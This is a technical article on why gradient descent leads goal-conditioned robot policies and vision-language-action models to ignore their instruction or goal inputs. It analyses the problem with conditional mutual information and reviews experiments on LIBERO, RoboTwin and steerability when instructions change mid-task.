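# Why gradient descent learns to ignore goal inputs in goal-conditioned policies

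## Goal-conditioned policies and what it means to ignore a goal

A goal-conditioned policy is a program, usually a neural network, that chooses actions based on an observation of the present situation and a statement of the goal. Robots that take written instructions use such policies, as do navigation agents that can head for any of several targets. After training, some of these policies act on the observation but barely respond to the goal. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues) describes a robot that is moving towards an oven when it receives the instruction "put the bowl in the sink", and closes the oven instead. The robot can complete both tasks separately, so a lack of motor skill does not explain the failure.

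### The policy, the goal and the training loss

A goal-conditioned policy is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given observation s and goal g. If the policy also receives its recent history, s includes that history. *Hindsight Policy Gradients* (Rauber, Mutz and colleagues, 2017) defines the policy as a probability distribution over actions for every combination of state and goal, so it has a value even for pairs of observation and goal that never occurred together in training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives "universal policy" as another name.

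A goal can be a target state, such as the coordinates that a four-legged robot should reach in a maze, or an image of the finished task. It can also be a sentence. Language is easy to encode but leaves physical detail open, as the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out, while a goal image specifies that detail but is sensitive to changes in viewpoint or object appearance. A goal can also be a number. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) conditions the policy on a desired return, which is the total reward the agent should go on to collect.

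Much of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models, or VLAs. These robot policies are built on a pretrained vision-language model and take camera images and a written instruction as inputs. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) restricts the term to systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes a language model that only selects from a set of predefined skills. In many VLAs, a separate network called the action expert turns the vision-language model's features into continuous motor commands.

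The usual way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning: collect demonstrations, then train the network to predict the recorded actions. The loss over a dataset D is

L(π) = −E₍s,g,a₎∼D [ log₂ π(a | s, g) ]

The loss on an example is 0 if the policy gave the recorded action probability 1, one bit if it gave probability 1/2, and three bits if it gave probability 1/8. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the objective for VLAs, with an image for s and an instruction for g. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) uses the same objective for target states and for returns. It takes the goal label from the recording itself, for instance a state that the agent visited later, which is called hindsight relabelling. Some VLAs are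 instead trained with flow matching, which minimises a squared error so that the network learns to turn random noise into an action step by step. The aim is still to reproduce the distribution of recorded actions given the inputs, so the same reasoning applies, though the loss is no longer measured in bits.

The teacher can be a person or a planner that searches for a route to the goal. If the planner is too slow to run at every step, engineers can train a fast policy to copy its choices. The recordings then contain the planner's actions, but the loss is the same, so the policy may still learn to ignore the goal even though the planner uses it.

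### How many bits the goal adds

Entropy measures the uncertainty of an outcome in bits:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The conditional entropy H(A | S) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who already has the observation. Conditional mutual information is the further drop in uncertainty when that person learns the goal as well:

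I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G)

An operator records runs of a small robot at a fork in a corridor. For each run, the operator flips a fair coin, gives the instruction "left" for heads or "right" for tails, and steers accordingly. The fork looks the same every time, so the image leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the turn. The instruction removes all of it, so the goal adds 1 bit. If the operator also switches on a lamp at the fork whenever the coin lands heads, the image alone determines the turn and the goal adds 0 bits, although the instructions are as accurate as before. If the lamp matches the coin in nine runs out of ten, the goal adds about 0.47 bits.

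With the goal as an input, the lowest training loss any policy can reach on the recorded distribution is H(A | S, G). For a goal-blind policy, which receives no goal, the lowest loss is H(A | S). Removing the goal therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by the difference, I(A; G | S). In the corridor with the reliable lamp, this difference is zero. It can never exceed H(G | S), the uncertainty about the goal that remains given the observation. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to robot data.

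### Redundant goals and idle goal inputs

A goal is redundant when it adds no information about the recorded action beyond what the other inputs provide, that is, when I(A; G | S) = 0 in the data. A goal input is idle when changing the goal, with observation and history fixed, leaves the policy's action distribution unchanged, so that π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, g′). Redundancy is a property of the recordings and can be established before training, while idleness is a property of the trained network. Papers don't always distinguish the two, partly because conditional mutual information can measure both. Lian and colleagues apply it to the dataset, whereas Chen and colleagues, in *ReSteer*, estimate it from actions sampled from the policy.

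All four combinations are possible:

| | The action depends on the goal | The goal input is idle |
|---|---|---|
| **The goal is informative** | There is no lamp, and the robot turns as instructed. | There is no lamp, and the robot turns left or right at random, whatever the instruction. |
| **The goal is redundant** | Lamp and instruction always agreed in training. When they conflict, the robot turns as instructed. | Lamp and instruction always agreed in training. When they conflict, the robot turns by the lamp. |

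A policy that ignores an informative goal fails to fit the data. The robot that turns at random has a loss of 1 bit at the fork where 0 was possible, so further training can reduce it. When the goal is redundant, a policy can fit the data whether it uses the goal or ignores it, so both robots in the bottom row have a loss of 0. No recording pairs a lit lamp with the instruction "right", so the loss doesn't constrain what the policy does in that case. Its behavior there depends on the network's structure, its starting weights or the course of training.

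Ignoring the goal input is a fault only where different goals require different actions. On the straight stretch before the fork, both instructions require driving forward, so a correct policy takes the same action whichever one it is given.

VLA experiments support the bottom row of the table. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, so that the viewpoint identified the task. At test time they swapped the viewpoints, and some models reached for the object that matched the viewpoint. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, did not, but this doesn't show that it followed the instruction, since a robot can fail to follow either. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a similar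 experiment in which, with the views swapped, the baseline VLA never completed the commanded task and often carried out the one that belonged to the view.

### A goal that the policy uses wrongly

A robot can respond to a changed instruction and still do the wrong thing. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. They kept the scene the same but requested a different object in it, then recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location of the scene's original task, so their goal input had almost no effect. Three related models, π₀, π₀-FAST and in most episodes π₀.₅, went to where the newly requested object had stood during training, even though it now stood somewhere else. The instruction did change where these models moved the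 arm, but it selected a remembered location instead of an object in the image.

In π₀.₅, the same instruction had two opposing effects. After the requested object was moved, the arm reached it in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route by which the instruction acts through the image features reduced that count to 0, while blocking the direct route from instruction to action raised it to 64. Making the policy more sensitive to the instruction would strengthen both effects, so a fix for an ignored input might not help here.

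SmolVLA followed the scene in these tests but did not follow the viewpoint in those of Gerigk and colleagues. Whatever protected it in their tests does not protect it from all shortcuts (features that predict the right action in training but should not determine it).

### Why the loss does not reveal the fault, and a goal swap can

Held-out loss, the loss on recordings set aside from training, is the standard check on whether a network has learned something general. Here it can't distinguish the robot that turns by the lamp from the robot that turns by the instruction. Both score equally well because the held-out runs come from the same operator in the same corridor with the same lamp. Even where the goal does matter, it may matter only briefly. If the fork takes up one frame in a hundred, a policy that guesses there adds one bit of loss on that frame but only a hundredth of a bit on average,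 which is easy to miss. Emmons and colleagues also found held-out loss to be an unreliable guide to performance in a simulated kitchen, though possibly for reasons unrelated to ignored goals.

A policy that ignores its goal completely should do no better than a goal-blind one, so a lower loss is evidence that the policy uses its goal. On two collections of real-robot recordings, Lian and colleagues report an action loss of 0.13 for a model without instructions and 0.08 for the full model. They call the figures comparable and conclude that vision alone fits the recordings reasonably well, but the gap suggests that the full model made some use of the instruction. Equal losses would not show that a policy ignores its goal, because when the goal is redundant, the two losses are equal whichever input the policy uses.

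Success rates have the same weakness when the test scenes repeat the training scenes. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a 97.1% success rate for OpenVLA-OFT on the standard LIBERO tasks. When they kept the layouts but gave instructions for other feasible tasks, the model completed the new task in 0.4% of episodes and the original task in 78.6%.

In a goal swap, we change the goal, keep the observation the same, and record whether the action changes. This reveals the fault because it tests pairs that are missing from the recordings, such as the lit lamp with the instruction "right". The strictest form of the test compares the action distributions for two goals at the same observation. Most robot studies instead start from the same scene and run whole episodes, during which the observations soon diverge.

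A policy that fails when its instruction is swapped may be unable to do the new task. Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the familiar object from the scene. With identical instructions, average success across three VLAs rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object caused part of the failure, but much of the rest was inability. Empty instructions are a weaker test than conflicting ones. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT lifted the original training object in 90% of episodes with an empty instruction, but the familiar task is a reasonable default when nothing is requested, and a policy with that default might still respond to a real request. π₀.₅ does so to some extent. Fang and colleagues found that its grasps centred on the training object when the instruction was blank and spread over both objects when the instruction named another. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*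 (2026) acknowledges that its own prompts (negated, blank and swapped) were very basic, and that instructions involving several objects and actions would give stronger evidence.

### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why policies learn to ignore goal inputs. Lian and colleagues attribute it to recordings in which the scene alone reveals the goal, and Chen and colleagues, in *ReSteer*, to recordings in which the trajectories of different tasks barely overlap. Research on policies that receive their own history describes a copycat problem, in which the policy recovers its previous action from that history and repeats it. Xu and colleagues argue that training is biased towards vision-only policies because each demonstration contains many frames and actions but only one instruction. To avoid a vision-only shortcut, *APT* (2026) trains the network as a vision-only policy first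 and adds language afterwards. Another possible explanation is that gradient descent fits whichever predictive input is easiest to learn, which leaves little error for the goal input to correct. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the pretrained backbone and earlier training on actions matter as well as the data. Fang and colleagues point to both data and architecture, because the data contain few tasks per scene and the network receives hundreds or thousands of image tokens (the units in which it takes its input) but only a few dozen for the instruction.

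## When the scene already reveals the goal

Lian et al. and Xu et al. trace ignored instructions to how people record robot data. An operator typically sets up a scene and repeats one task in it many times, which saves rearranging the objects between runs. Lian et al. call this goal-driven data collection. If a cabinet appears only in recordings of "open the cabinet", and a bottle only in recordings of "pick up the bottle", the image is enough to predict the recorded actions. A policy can then reach a low training loss without using the instruction.

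Combining many such recordings does not remove the problem. Suppose a dataset contains 100 equally frequent tasks, each recorded in its own scene. Without the image, the uncertainty about the task is H(G) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The image identifies the task, so H(G | S) = 0 and all 100 instructions are redundant. To make them informative, the operator would have to record several tasks in the same scene.

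### What it costs to ignore the goal

Conditional mutual information is symmetric, so it can be written in terms of the action or in terms of the goal:

I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G) = H(G | S) − H(G | S, A)

Both forms equal H(A | S) + H(G | S) − H(A, G | S), which stays the same when A and G change places. The last term, H(G | S, A), is the uncertainty about the goal that remains for someone who knows both the scene and the action. If the goals come from a finite list, that uncertainty cannot be negative, and dropping it gives the bound

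I(A; G | S) ≤ H(G | S)

Once the scene is known, the number of bits the goal adds about the action is at most the number of bits of uncertainty remaining about the goal. If the scene fully determines the goal, the goal adds no information about the action.

The two sides are equal when the scene and action together identify the goal, as at the corridor fork, where a left turn implies the instruction "left". They differ on the straight stretch before the fork. Without the lamp, the image there leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the instruction, but knowing the instruction still doesn't help predict the action. The goal input is therefore always redundant when the scene reveals the goal, and it can be redundant even when the scene doesn't.

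The training loss follows from the same quantities. For a policy that receives the goal, the expected log loss splits into two parts:

L(π) = H(A | S, G) + E[ D( p(· | S, G) ‖ π(· | S, G) ) ]

Here p is the distribution of recorded actions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits it costs to predict with π when the actions actually follow p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the lowest possible loss is H(A | S, G). The same split for a goal-blind policy gives a lowest loss of H(A | S). The policy that reaches it is

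p(a | s) = Σ₍g₎ p(g | s) p(a | s, g)

which mixes the actions for the different goals in proportion to how often each goal occurs in that scene. The difference between the two minima is exactly I(A; G | S), which the bound limits to H(G | S).

In flow matching, the counterpart to this gap is the mean squared distance between the best prediction with the goal and the best prediction without it. That distance is also zero when the goal is redundant, but it depends on the scale of the actions, so a bound in bits does not directly apply to it.

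As an example, imagine an operator who records two tasks equally often: putting a bowl in a drawer and putting it on a stove. The drawer tends to be open at the start of the drawer runs and closed at the start of the stove runs. This cue matches the task in 95% of runs of each kind, and the images are otherwise alike. Once the arm has lifted the bowl, it has to turn towards the drawer or the stove. At that step the scene leaves

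H(G | S) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits

At steps where the action identifies the goal, the instruction adds as much information about the action as there is uncertainty about the goal once the scene is known. If the goal matters in only one step out of ten, the average gain per step is a tenth of that amount.

| How often the drawer matches the task | Bits the goal adds at the turn | Bits per step, averaged over the run |
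|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 0.029 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The 5% of runs in which the drawer does not match the task account for three quarters of the 0.286 bits. The best goal-blind policy assigns probability 0.95 to the turn that the drawer suggests, so its loss at the turn is about 0.07 bits when the drawer matches the task and 4.3 bits when it does not. If an engineer discarded the mismatched runs as untidy, the data would contain no evidence that the instruction matters.

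A policy that ignores the goal can have a low training loss and still fail often in use. With a 99% cue, ignoring the goal adds only 0.008 bits per step to the loss on the recordings. If a user later chooses tasks without regard to the drawer, the same policy takes the bowl to the wrong place half the time.

### Training without instructions

Lian and colleagues tested how strongly robot data depend on language by training a VLA without instructions. The VLA combined a pretrained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, with an action expert. They compared it in three settings with the same design trained with instructions.

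In one experiment, the researchers trained one model with instructions and one without, using simulated recordings of a humanoid robot at a table. They tested both on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. The model without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and the model with instructions succeeded in 47.8%. The researchers conclude that the training and test scenes are so similar that the network can learn a nearly deterministic mapping from image to action.

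The averages are nearly equal, but the results differ widely between tasks. Without instructions, the model did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46% with them), but much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%) or from a cutting board to a tiered basket (20% against 56%). With 50 trials per task, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of nearly ten points, so the two large losses are unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. Separately trained models can also differ in which tasks they do well. Even so, the instruction may well have mattered in some of these tasks.

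LIBERO gives a cleaner comparison because its suites of ten tasks differ in what the scene reveals about the goal. *DIVA* (2026) describes how the suites vary objects, positions and goals. Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and another without, both on all four suites, and ran 500 trials per suite.

| LIBERO suite | What distinguishes the tasks | Success with instructions | Success without |
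|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the target object stands | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | Which object the robot should move | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | Objects, layouts and sequences of steps | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | The goal alone, with the same objects in the same arrangement | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Goal suite, the opening image leaves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the task. A skilled policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random would succeed about 10% of the time, close to the observed 9.8%. The same network, trained the same way, succeeded in at least 86% of trials on every other suite, so a general lack of skill does not explain the low success rate.

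Lian and colleagues describe the results on the other three suites as comparable with and without language, which is fair for Object. But the losses of 7.6 points on Spatial and 6.0 on Long are larger than sampling error would normally produce in 500 trials, so the instruction probably helped there too. In Spatial, two identical bowls may differ only in their position relative to other objects, and an instruction describing that position could help a policy with imprecise visual judgement.

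Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same pattern in a policy with 48.9 million parameters, compared with billions in most VLAs, and no pretrained vision-language model. When they retrained it without language, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, while success on the other suites fell by at most 11.2 points.

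To measure directly what the scene reveals, they also trained a small classifier to name the task from the policy's image features, then tested it on the first frame of each evaluation episode. Without language, the classifier was 8.6% accurate on LIBERO-Goal, about the same as guessing, and more than 99.9% accurate on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks.

In the randomised RoboTwin scenes, the classifier erred in 0.08% of episodes. By Fano's inequality, which uses a guesser's error rate to limit the remaining uncertainty, H(G | S) at the first frame is at most about 0.014 bits, compared with 5.6 bits without the image. The instruction can therefore add almost nothing to what the first frame already reveals about the goal. Removing the instruction slightly raised success, from 75.8% to 78.5% in clean scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in randomised ones. Chen and colleagues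 trained with a single random seed, so the rise may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the policy needed its instructions.

The argument also predicts that policies will use instructions when the scene doesn't reveal the task. *MESA* (2026) supports this with a benchmark in which the objects and their positions vary between episodes. With randomly chosen instructions, π₀.₅ succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task.

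### A small loss gap on real recordings

Lian and colleagues also trained on BridgeData V2, a large collection of real-robot recordings whose scenes are far more varied than those of a simulated benchmark. The loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They consider these losses comparable, so they infer that even varied recordings contain visual cues, such as lighting or background features, from which a network can predict the action.

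It is hard to tell whether 0.13 is close to 0.08. The first figure is about 60% higher, but both are squared errors from flow matching rather than bits, so the importance of the 0.05 difference depends on how much error there was to remove. The loss of a model that received neither image nor instruction would provide a baseline. If that loss were 1, the image would account for nearly all the improvement, whereas if it were 0.2, the instruction would account for a large part of it.

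Flow matching also has a minimum error above zero, because even a perfect network cannot fully recover the noise and the action from their mixture. The instruction therefore accounts for a larger share of the reducible error than of the total error.

The researchers then tested the model without instructions in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings, and it succeeded in almost no trials. They attribute the failure to its reliance on visual cues that the simulator lacks. However, the same design trained with instructions averaged 55.2% on the simulator's four tasks. Its training data also included a second collection, Fractal, so the comparison is not exact, but the change in appearance alone is unlikely to explain a score near zero. If ordinary training had turned the model with instructions into a vision-only policy, it should have failed too, so its success suggests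 that it had learned something from the instructions.

### Many frames, one instruction

Xu and colleagues argue that policies learn to ignore instructions because each demonstration has many frames but only one instruction, so in a demonstration of T frames, images and actions are T times as diverse as language. Their formal argument also assumes that frames from tasks with different instructions rarely look alike. The image then nearly determines the instruction, so H(G | S) is at most some small number ε. By the bound above, the best goal-blind policy's loss is at most ε higher than that of the best goal-using policy.

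Having many frames per instruction does not establish that assumption, because redundancy depends on whether similar frames occur with different instructions. Each run through the corridor without a lamp also pairs many frames with one instruction, yet the instruction adds a full bit of information at the fork. LIBERO-Goal has the same imbalance, and a policy without instructions fails there. However, extra frames from parts of the run where the goal makes no difference dilute the goal's contribution to the average loss.

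To check the assumption, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the instruction from a random frame. They report a remaining entropy of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for their LIBERO data, which has ten instructions, and 0.072 for their own simulated pick-and-place dataset, which has 75. They conclude that LIBERO encourages visual shortcuts and that their own dataset makes language necessary.

The second figure is surprisingly low. Each scene in that dataset contains four randomly drawn objects, and the robot's target is a random choice among them, so the opening image should leave about 2 bits of uncertainty about the target. The figure is probably lower because a randomly selected frame may show the arm already reaching for the target or holding it. The classifier may also have memorised individual frames, since the researchers measured its entropy on its training data.

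Memorisation complicates any such measurement. If every image in a dataset is unique, even by a few pixels, a lookup table could retrieve the instruction from the image. The conditional entropy of the instruction given the image is then zero, even for the corridor without a lamp. A policy in use meets new scenes, so the measurement should test whether a rule for predicting the goal from the scene also holds for them. Testing on the first frames of new episodes, as Chen and colleagues did, comes closer to this.

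The pick-and-place results also include failures that redundancy does not explain well. π₀ succeeded in only 26% of trials with familiar objects and often picked up the wrong one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's low conditional entropy, but they also attribute the smaller drop in performance on new objects to its comparatively high conditional entropy. The target was chosen at random from four visible objects, so the opening scene did not reveal it. π₀ must have failed to use an informative instruction, perhaps because it had not learned to match names to objects.

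Lian and colleagues offer another, less convincing measurement. They tested how well two trained models predict the instruction from the image in LIBERO-Goal. The standard model's average loss was 8.51 nats per token (about 12.3 bits), and their improved model, *LangForce*, averaged 9.47 nats (about 13.7 bits). They interpret the higher loss as a sign that their method preserves the proper uncertainty about the task.

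But identifying one of ten equally likely instructions takes only 3.3 bits in total, spread over several tokens. Both models therefore predict the text far worse than the scene's ambiguity can explain, and the figures mainly reflect how poorly they predict language after training on robot data. H(G | S) is also a property of the recordings, so it cannot differ between two models evaluated on the same data.

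### Dispensable instructions and ignored instructions

Training a network without instructions shows how well a policy can do without them, but not how a network trained with instructions uses them. On LIBERO-Object, both networks succeed almost every time, but the one trained with instructions could be relying on the image, the instruction or both.

The full model scores 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal, which no policy could do without using the instructions. Lian and colleagues trained this one model on all four suites, so it cannot have become a vision-only policy in general. If it ignores instructions, it does so only in scenes where it can succeed without them.

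*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object barely changed when the full model was given a blank instruction, so it can do these tasks without the instruction. This test does not show what happens when the instruction and scene conflict. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested that case with goal swaps on the same suite and found that one VLA ignored the new instruction while another sometimes followed it.

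Lian and colleagues make a stronger claim than their experiments support. They write that when the scene determines the instruction, the vanishing mutual information prevents the model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, g) = p(a | s) · p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

If a scene always occurs with the same goal, p(g | s, a) and p(g | s) both equal 1 for that goal. Their ratio is then 1, so the policy reduces to p(a | s), which does not depend on the goal.

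For any other goal in that scene, both probabilities are 0, so the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. Bayes' rule therefore determines the policy only for scene-goal pairs that occur in the recordings. It does not constrain the pairs that a goal swap creates, such as the lit lamp with the instruction "right".

In practice, training still affects what the network does with the unrecorded pairs, because the same weights process all of them. A network that learns the meaning of "stove" in one scene may respond to the word in another. Earlier training can also make a network respond to the instruction. Xie and Alanwar made the instruction redundant by adding a coloured square that identified the task to every training image. The policy still completed a conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes.

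The claim is even weaker if the cue is only nearly perfect. When the drawer matches the task in 99% of runs, the remaining 1% contain conflicts, and the policy with the lowest loss follows the instruction in those runs. Learning this lowers the loss only slightly, but the data don't prevent it.

The bound therefore limits how much a policy can reduce its training loss by using the goal. Concluding that training will produce a policy that ignores the goal requires a further reason why gradient descent would prefer that policy over others with equal or slightly lower loss. Xu and colleagues give the same reason as *APT*, that a vision-only policy is simpler, but they assert this without proving it in their derivation.

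## When the recorded states already reveal the goal

When several tasks share a scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, a policy needs the instruction at the start of a run but may not need it a few movements later. Once the arm has moved towards the stove and away from the drawer, its position identifies the task, so the policy can predict the remaining actions from the current image alone.

### One fork in twenty steps

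Suppose the corridor without a lamp is a 20-step path with a fork at step 10, and the two branches never rejoin. The operator again flips a fair coin to choose between "left" and "right", and the policy's only inputs are the robot's current position and the instruction.

| Steps | Uncertainty about the goal, given the position | Uncertainty about the action, given the position | Bits the goal adds |
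|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| 11–20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The goal adds 1 bit of information over 20 steps, or 0.05 bits per step on average. The whole bit comes at the fork. The goal adds nothing on the straight stretch before it, and nothing afterward because the position already shows which instruction the operator gave.

These two stretches differ when a user changes the instruction during a run. At step 5, ignoring the change is correct. At step 15 on the left branch, a robot told "right" should turn round, but no recording shows this. A policy that responds to the instruction only at the fork reaches the lowest possible loss, as does one that would also turn round at step 15.

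The operator could remove this ambiguity by sometimes changing the instruction during a run. Suppose one left-hand run in ten switches to "right" at step 15 and the robot turns round. The current instruction then adds about 0.47 bits of information about the action at that step, so a policy that ignores it no longer has the lowest loss.

In *ReSteer*, Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a robot policy's image features. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish two runs that began in the same scene but followed different instructions. The classifier failed before the robot grasped anything and was almost always right afterwards. With only two runs, it could have used incidental differences between the recordings, but its early failure suggests that such differences were not enough to tell the runs apart.

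### Changing the instruction during a task

Chen and colleagues call a policy steerable if it can change tasks when the user changes the instruction. For a state s and a task k, let P₍k₎(s) be the probability that the policy completes k from s under the instruction for k. They choose a threshold α and call s steerable from task i to task j if two conditions hold:

- the policy can complete i from s, so P₍i₎(s) ≥ α;
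- if the instruction switches to j at s, the policy completes j with probability at least α.

A state is steerable in both directions if the same also holds with i and j swapped. The steerability coverage ratio is the number of such states divided by the number of states from which the policy can complete at least one of the two tasks.

For a policy without memory, the probability of success after switching to j at s is P₍j₎(s). Every state from which the policy can complete both tasks is therefore steerable in both directions. However, Chen and colleagues describe states where both tasks are feasible but switching fails. Under their definitions, this can happen only if the policy carries something over from before the switch. As with any goal swap, a switch may also fail because the policy can't do the new task from that position.

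The main experiment used the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. In each episode, the robot began one task and then received the instruction for one of the other nine. The switch points were spaced regularly over the first 100 steps, and each combination had ten episodes. The steerability score is the average success rate. It was 0.252 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.295 for MolmoACT and 0.403 for π₀.₅, although each model succeeds more than 90% of the time when it does the same tasks from the start.

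*DeRail* (2026) reports a similar test on three VLAs and two world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Goal by the step at which the instruction changed.

| Policy | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π₀ | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
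| π₀.₅ | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

At each switch, the researchers discarded any actions the policy had already planned and cleared its stored context. The policy therefore had no explicit record of the old instruction, but the arm was still in the position it had reached while following that instruction. *DeRail* attributes the failures partly to the demonstrations, which nearly always continue with an object once the gripper is close to it.

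The decline with later switches fits this explanation, but it would also occur if the new task became physically harder from the later positions. Two further results in *DeRail* help to separate the explanations. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still" and gave it that instruction during a task. When the gripper was near an object, the policy often kept moving towards it. Staying still requires no difficult movement, so physical difficulty is unlikely to explain this failure, though the fine-tuning data may have lacked examples of stopping close to an object.

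The other result comes from a correction that changes none of the policy's weights. At each step, the researchers compute the action for the new instruction and the action for a competing task whose demonstrations passed near the arm's current position. They then push the robot's movement further in the direction of the difference:

a₍final₎ = a₍new₎ + w (a₍new₎ − a₍competing₎)

The weight w is larger when the competing task's recorded path is closer, and the full method adds one such term for each competing task. If the instruction had no effect on the action, the difference would be zero and the correction would do nothing. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the correction raised π₀.₅'s success from 5.8% to 54.6% for switches between steps 15 and 21. So in many of these states the robot could do the new task, and the instruction did change the action, but too little to redirect the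 arm.

The correction was much less effective for switches between steps 21 and 27, where success rose from 0.8% to 14.2%. *DeRail* also shows a state in which the actions for four different instructions nearly coincide, leaving little difference to amplify. Inside π₀.₅, differences between the tasks persisted through the language backbone but became much weaker in the action expert, so the instruction had little influence on the motor command.

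### Adding a second instruction at the same state

Chen and colleagues link low steerability to a lack of overlap between tasks. Their main evidence is a plot of the gripper's recorded paths. Tasks whose paths overlap substantially, such as putting a bowl on a plate and putting it on a stove, tend to be easier to switch between. This is suggestive, but such tasks also involve similar movements, which could make switching easier even if overlap had no effect on how the policy uses its instruction.

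They also report a correlation of 0.74 between the steerability score and the conditional mutual information between instruction and action. This supports the idea that a policy must respond to instructions to switch tasks. But both measures are properties of the trained policy, so the correlation doesn't test whether overlap in the recordings produced that response.

A more direct test is to change the recordings. Chen and colleagues took a state from one task and chose a nearby state from another task at the same stage, for example before grasping. They generated a movement from the first state to the second, followed by the rest of the second task, under the second task's instruction. The original data contained the action for the first instruction near the starting state, so the policy now had examples of two instructions requiring different actions there. These examples resemble those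 from the operator who sometimes turns the robot round at step 15.

Fine-tuning π₀.₅ on the generated data raised steerability by 8.8 points. Further training on the policy's own successful switches brought the total gain to 11 points. The overlap explanation predicts this improvement, but the policy would still fail in about half of the switches.

The added data also taught the robot how to travel from one task's path to another's, a skill the original demonstrations did not show. Two other results suggest that this contributed to the gain:

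- A variant that supplied only the first few actions of each transition helped less than the full method. Those first actions already contrast the two instructions, so the rest of the movement probably mattered too.
- On three tasks from LIBERO-Object, the full method raised switching success from 25.8% to 44.1%, but it also raised ordinary success from 90.3% to 97.2%. The policy had therefore become better at the tasks themselves.

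A cleaner control would add the same amount of data showing the robot returning to its original task from unusual positions. That would teach recovery without pairing one state with two instructions. If switching improved just as much, the contrast between instructions would not be the cause of the improvement.

The improvement extended beyond the pairs of tasks in the added data. When Chen and colleagues used transitions for only five pairs, success rose by 3.9 points on those pairs and by 3.7 points on the others. The policy may have learned to rely more on instructions in general, or to recover from a wider range of positions.

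The same approach also helped on a real robot with four kitchen tasks. After fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, π₀.₅ completed 90% of single tasks but only 33% of switches. With the generated transitions, it completed 85% of single tasks and 73% of switches. The five switches reported individually average 40% without the transitions and 93% with them, which doesn't match the summary figures, but the gain is large in both.

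The results for one switch, from closing the oven to putting a bowl on the shelf, suggest that fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations can even reduce steerability. The policy succeeded in every trial before fine-tuning, in none after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and in 80% with the added transitions. However, before fine-tuning it completed the bowl task in only 20% of ordinary trials, so the perfect score may be partly due to a small number of trials or a favourable starting position.

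### Relabelling adds goals without adding actions

Researchers can get more goals from the same recordings through hindsight relabelling. Rauber and colleagues give the example of an agent travelling between cities, which can learn how to reach any city it visited, whatever its original destination. *GCHR* (2025) notes that behaviour cloning on such labels treats the recorded action as the only correct one for that state and goal.

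Relabelling can create many goals for the same state, but it does not add new actions. For example, suppose a bus always travels from the station to the market, then to the school, then to the harbour. At the market, relabelling produces the goals "school" and "harbour", both paired with the action "drive on". If the two labels are equally common, knowing the bus's position leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal, but learning the goal does not help predict the action.

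The earlier bound, based on uncertainty about the goal, would allow up to 1 bit here. A second bound gives the correct answer:

I(A; G | S) ≤ H(A | S)

The goal can't remove more uncertainty about the action than the state leaves. If the recorded behaviour always takes the same action in a given state, H(A | S) = 0 and the relabelled goals add no information about the action.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derive the policy that such training would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly fitted network:

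π(a | s, g) ∝ p(g | s, a) β(a | s)

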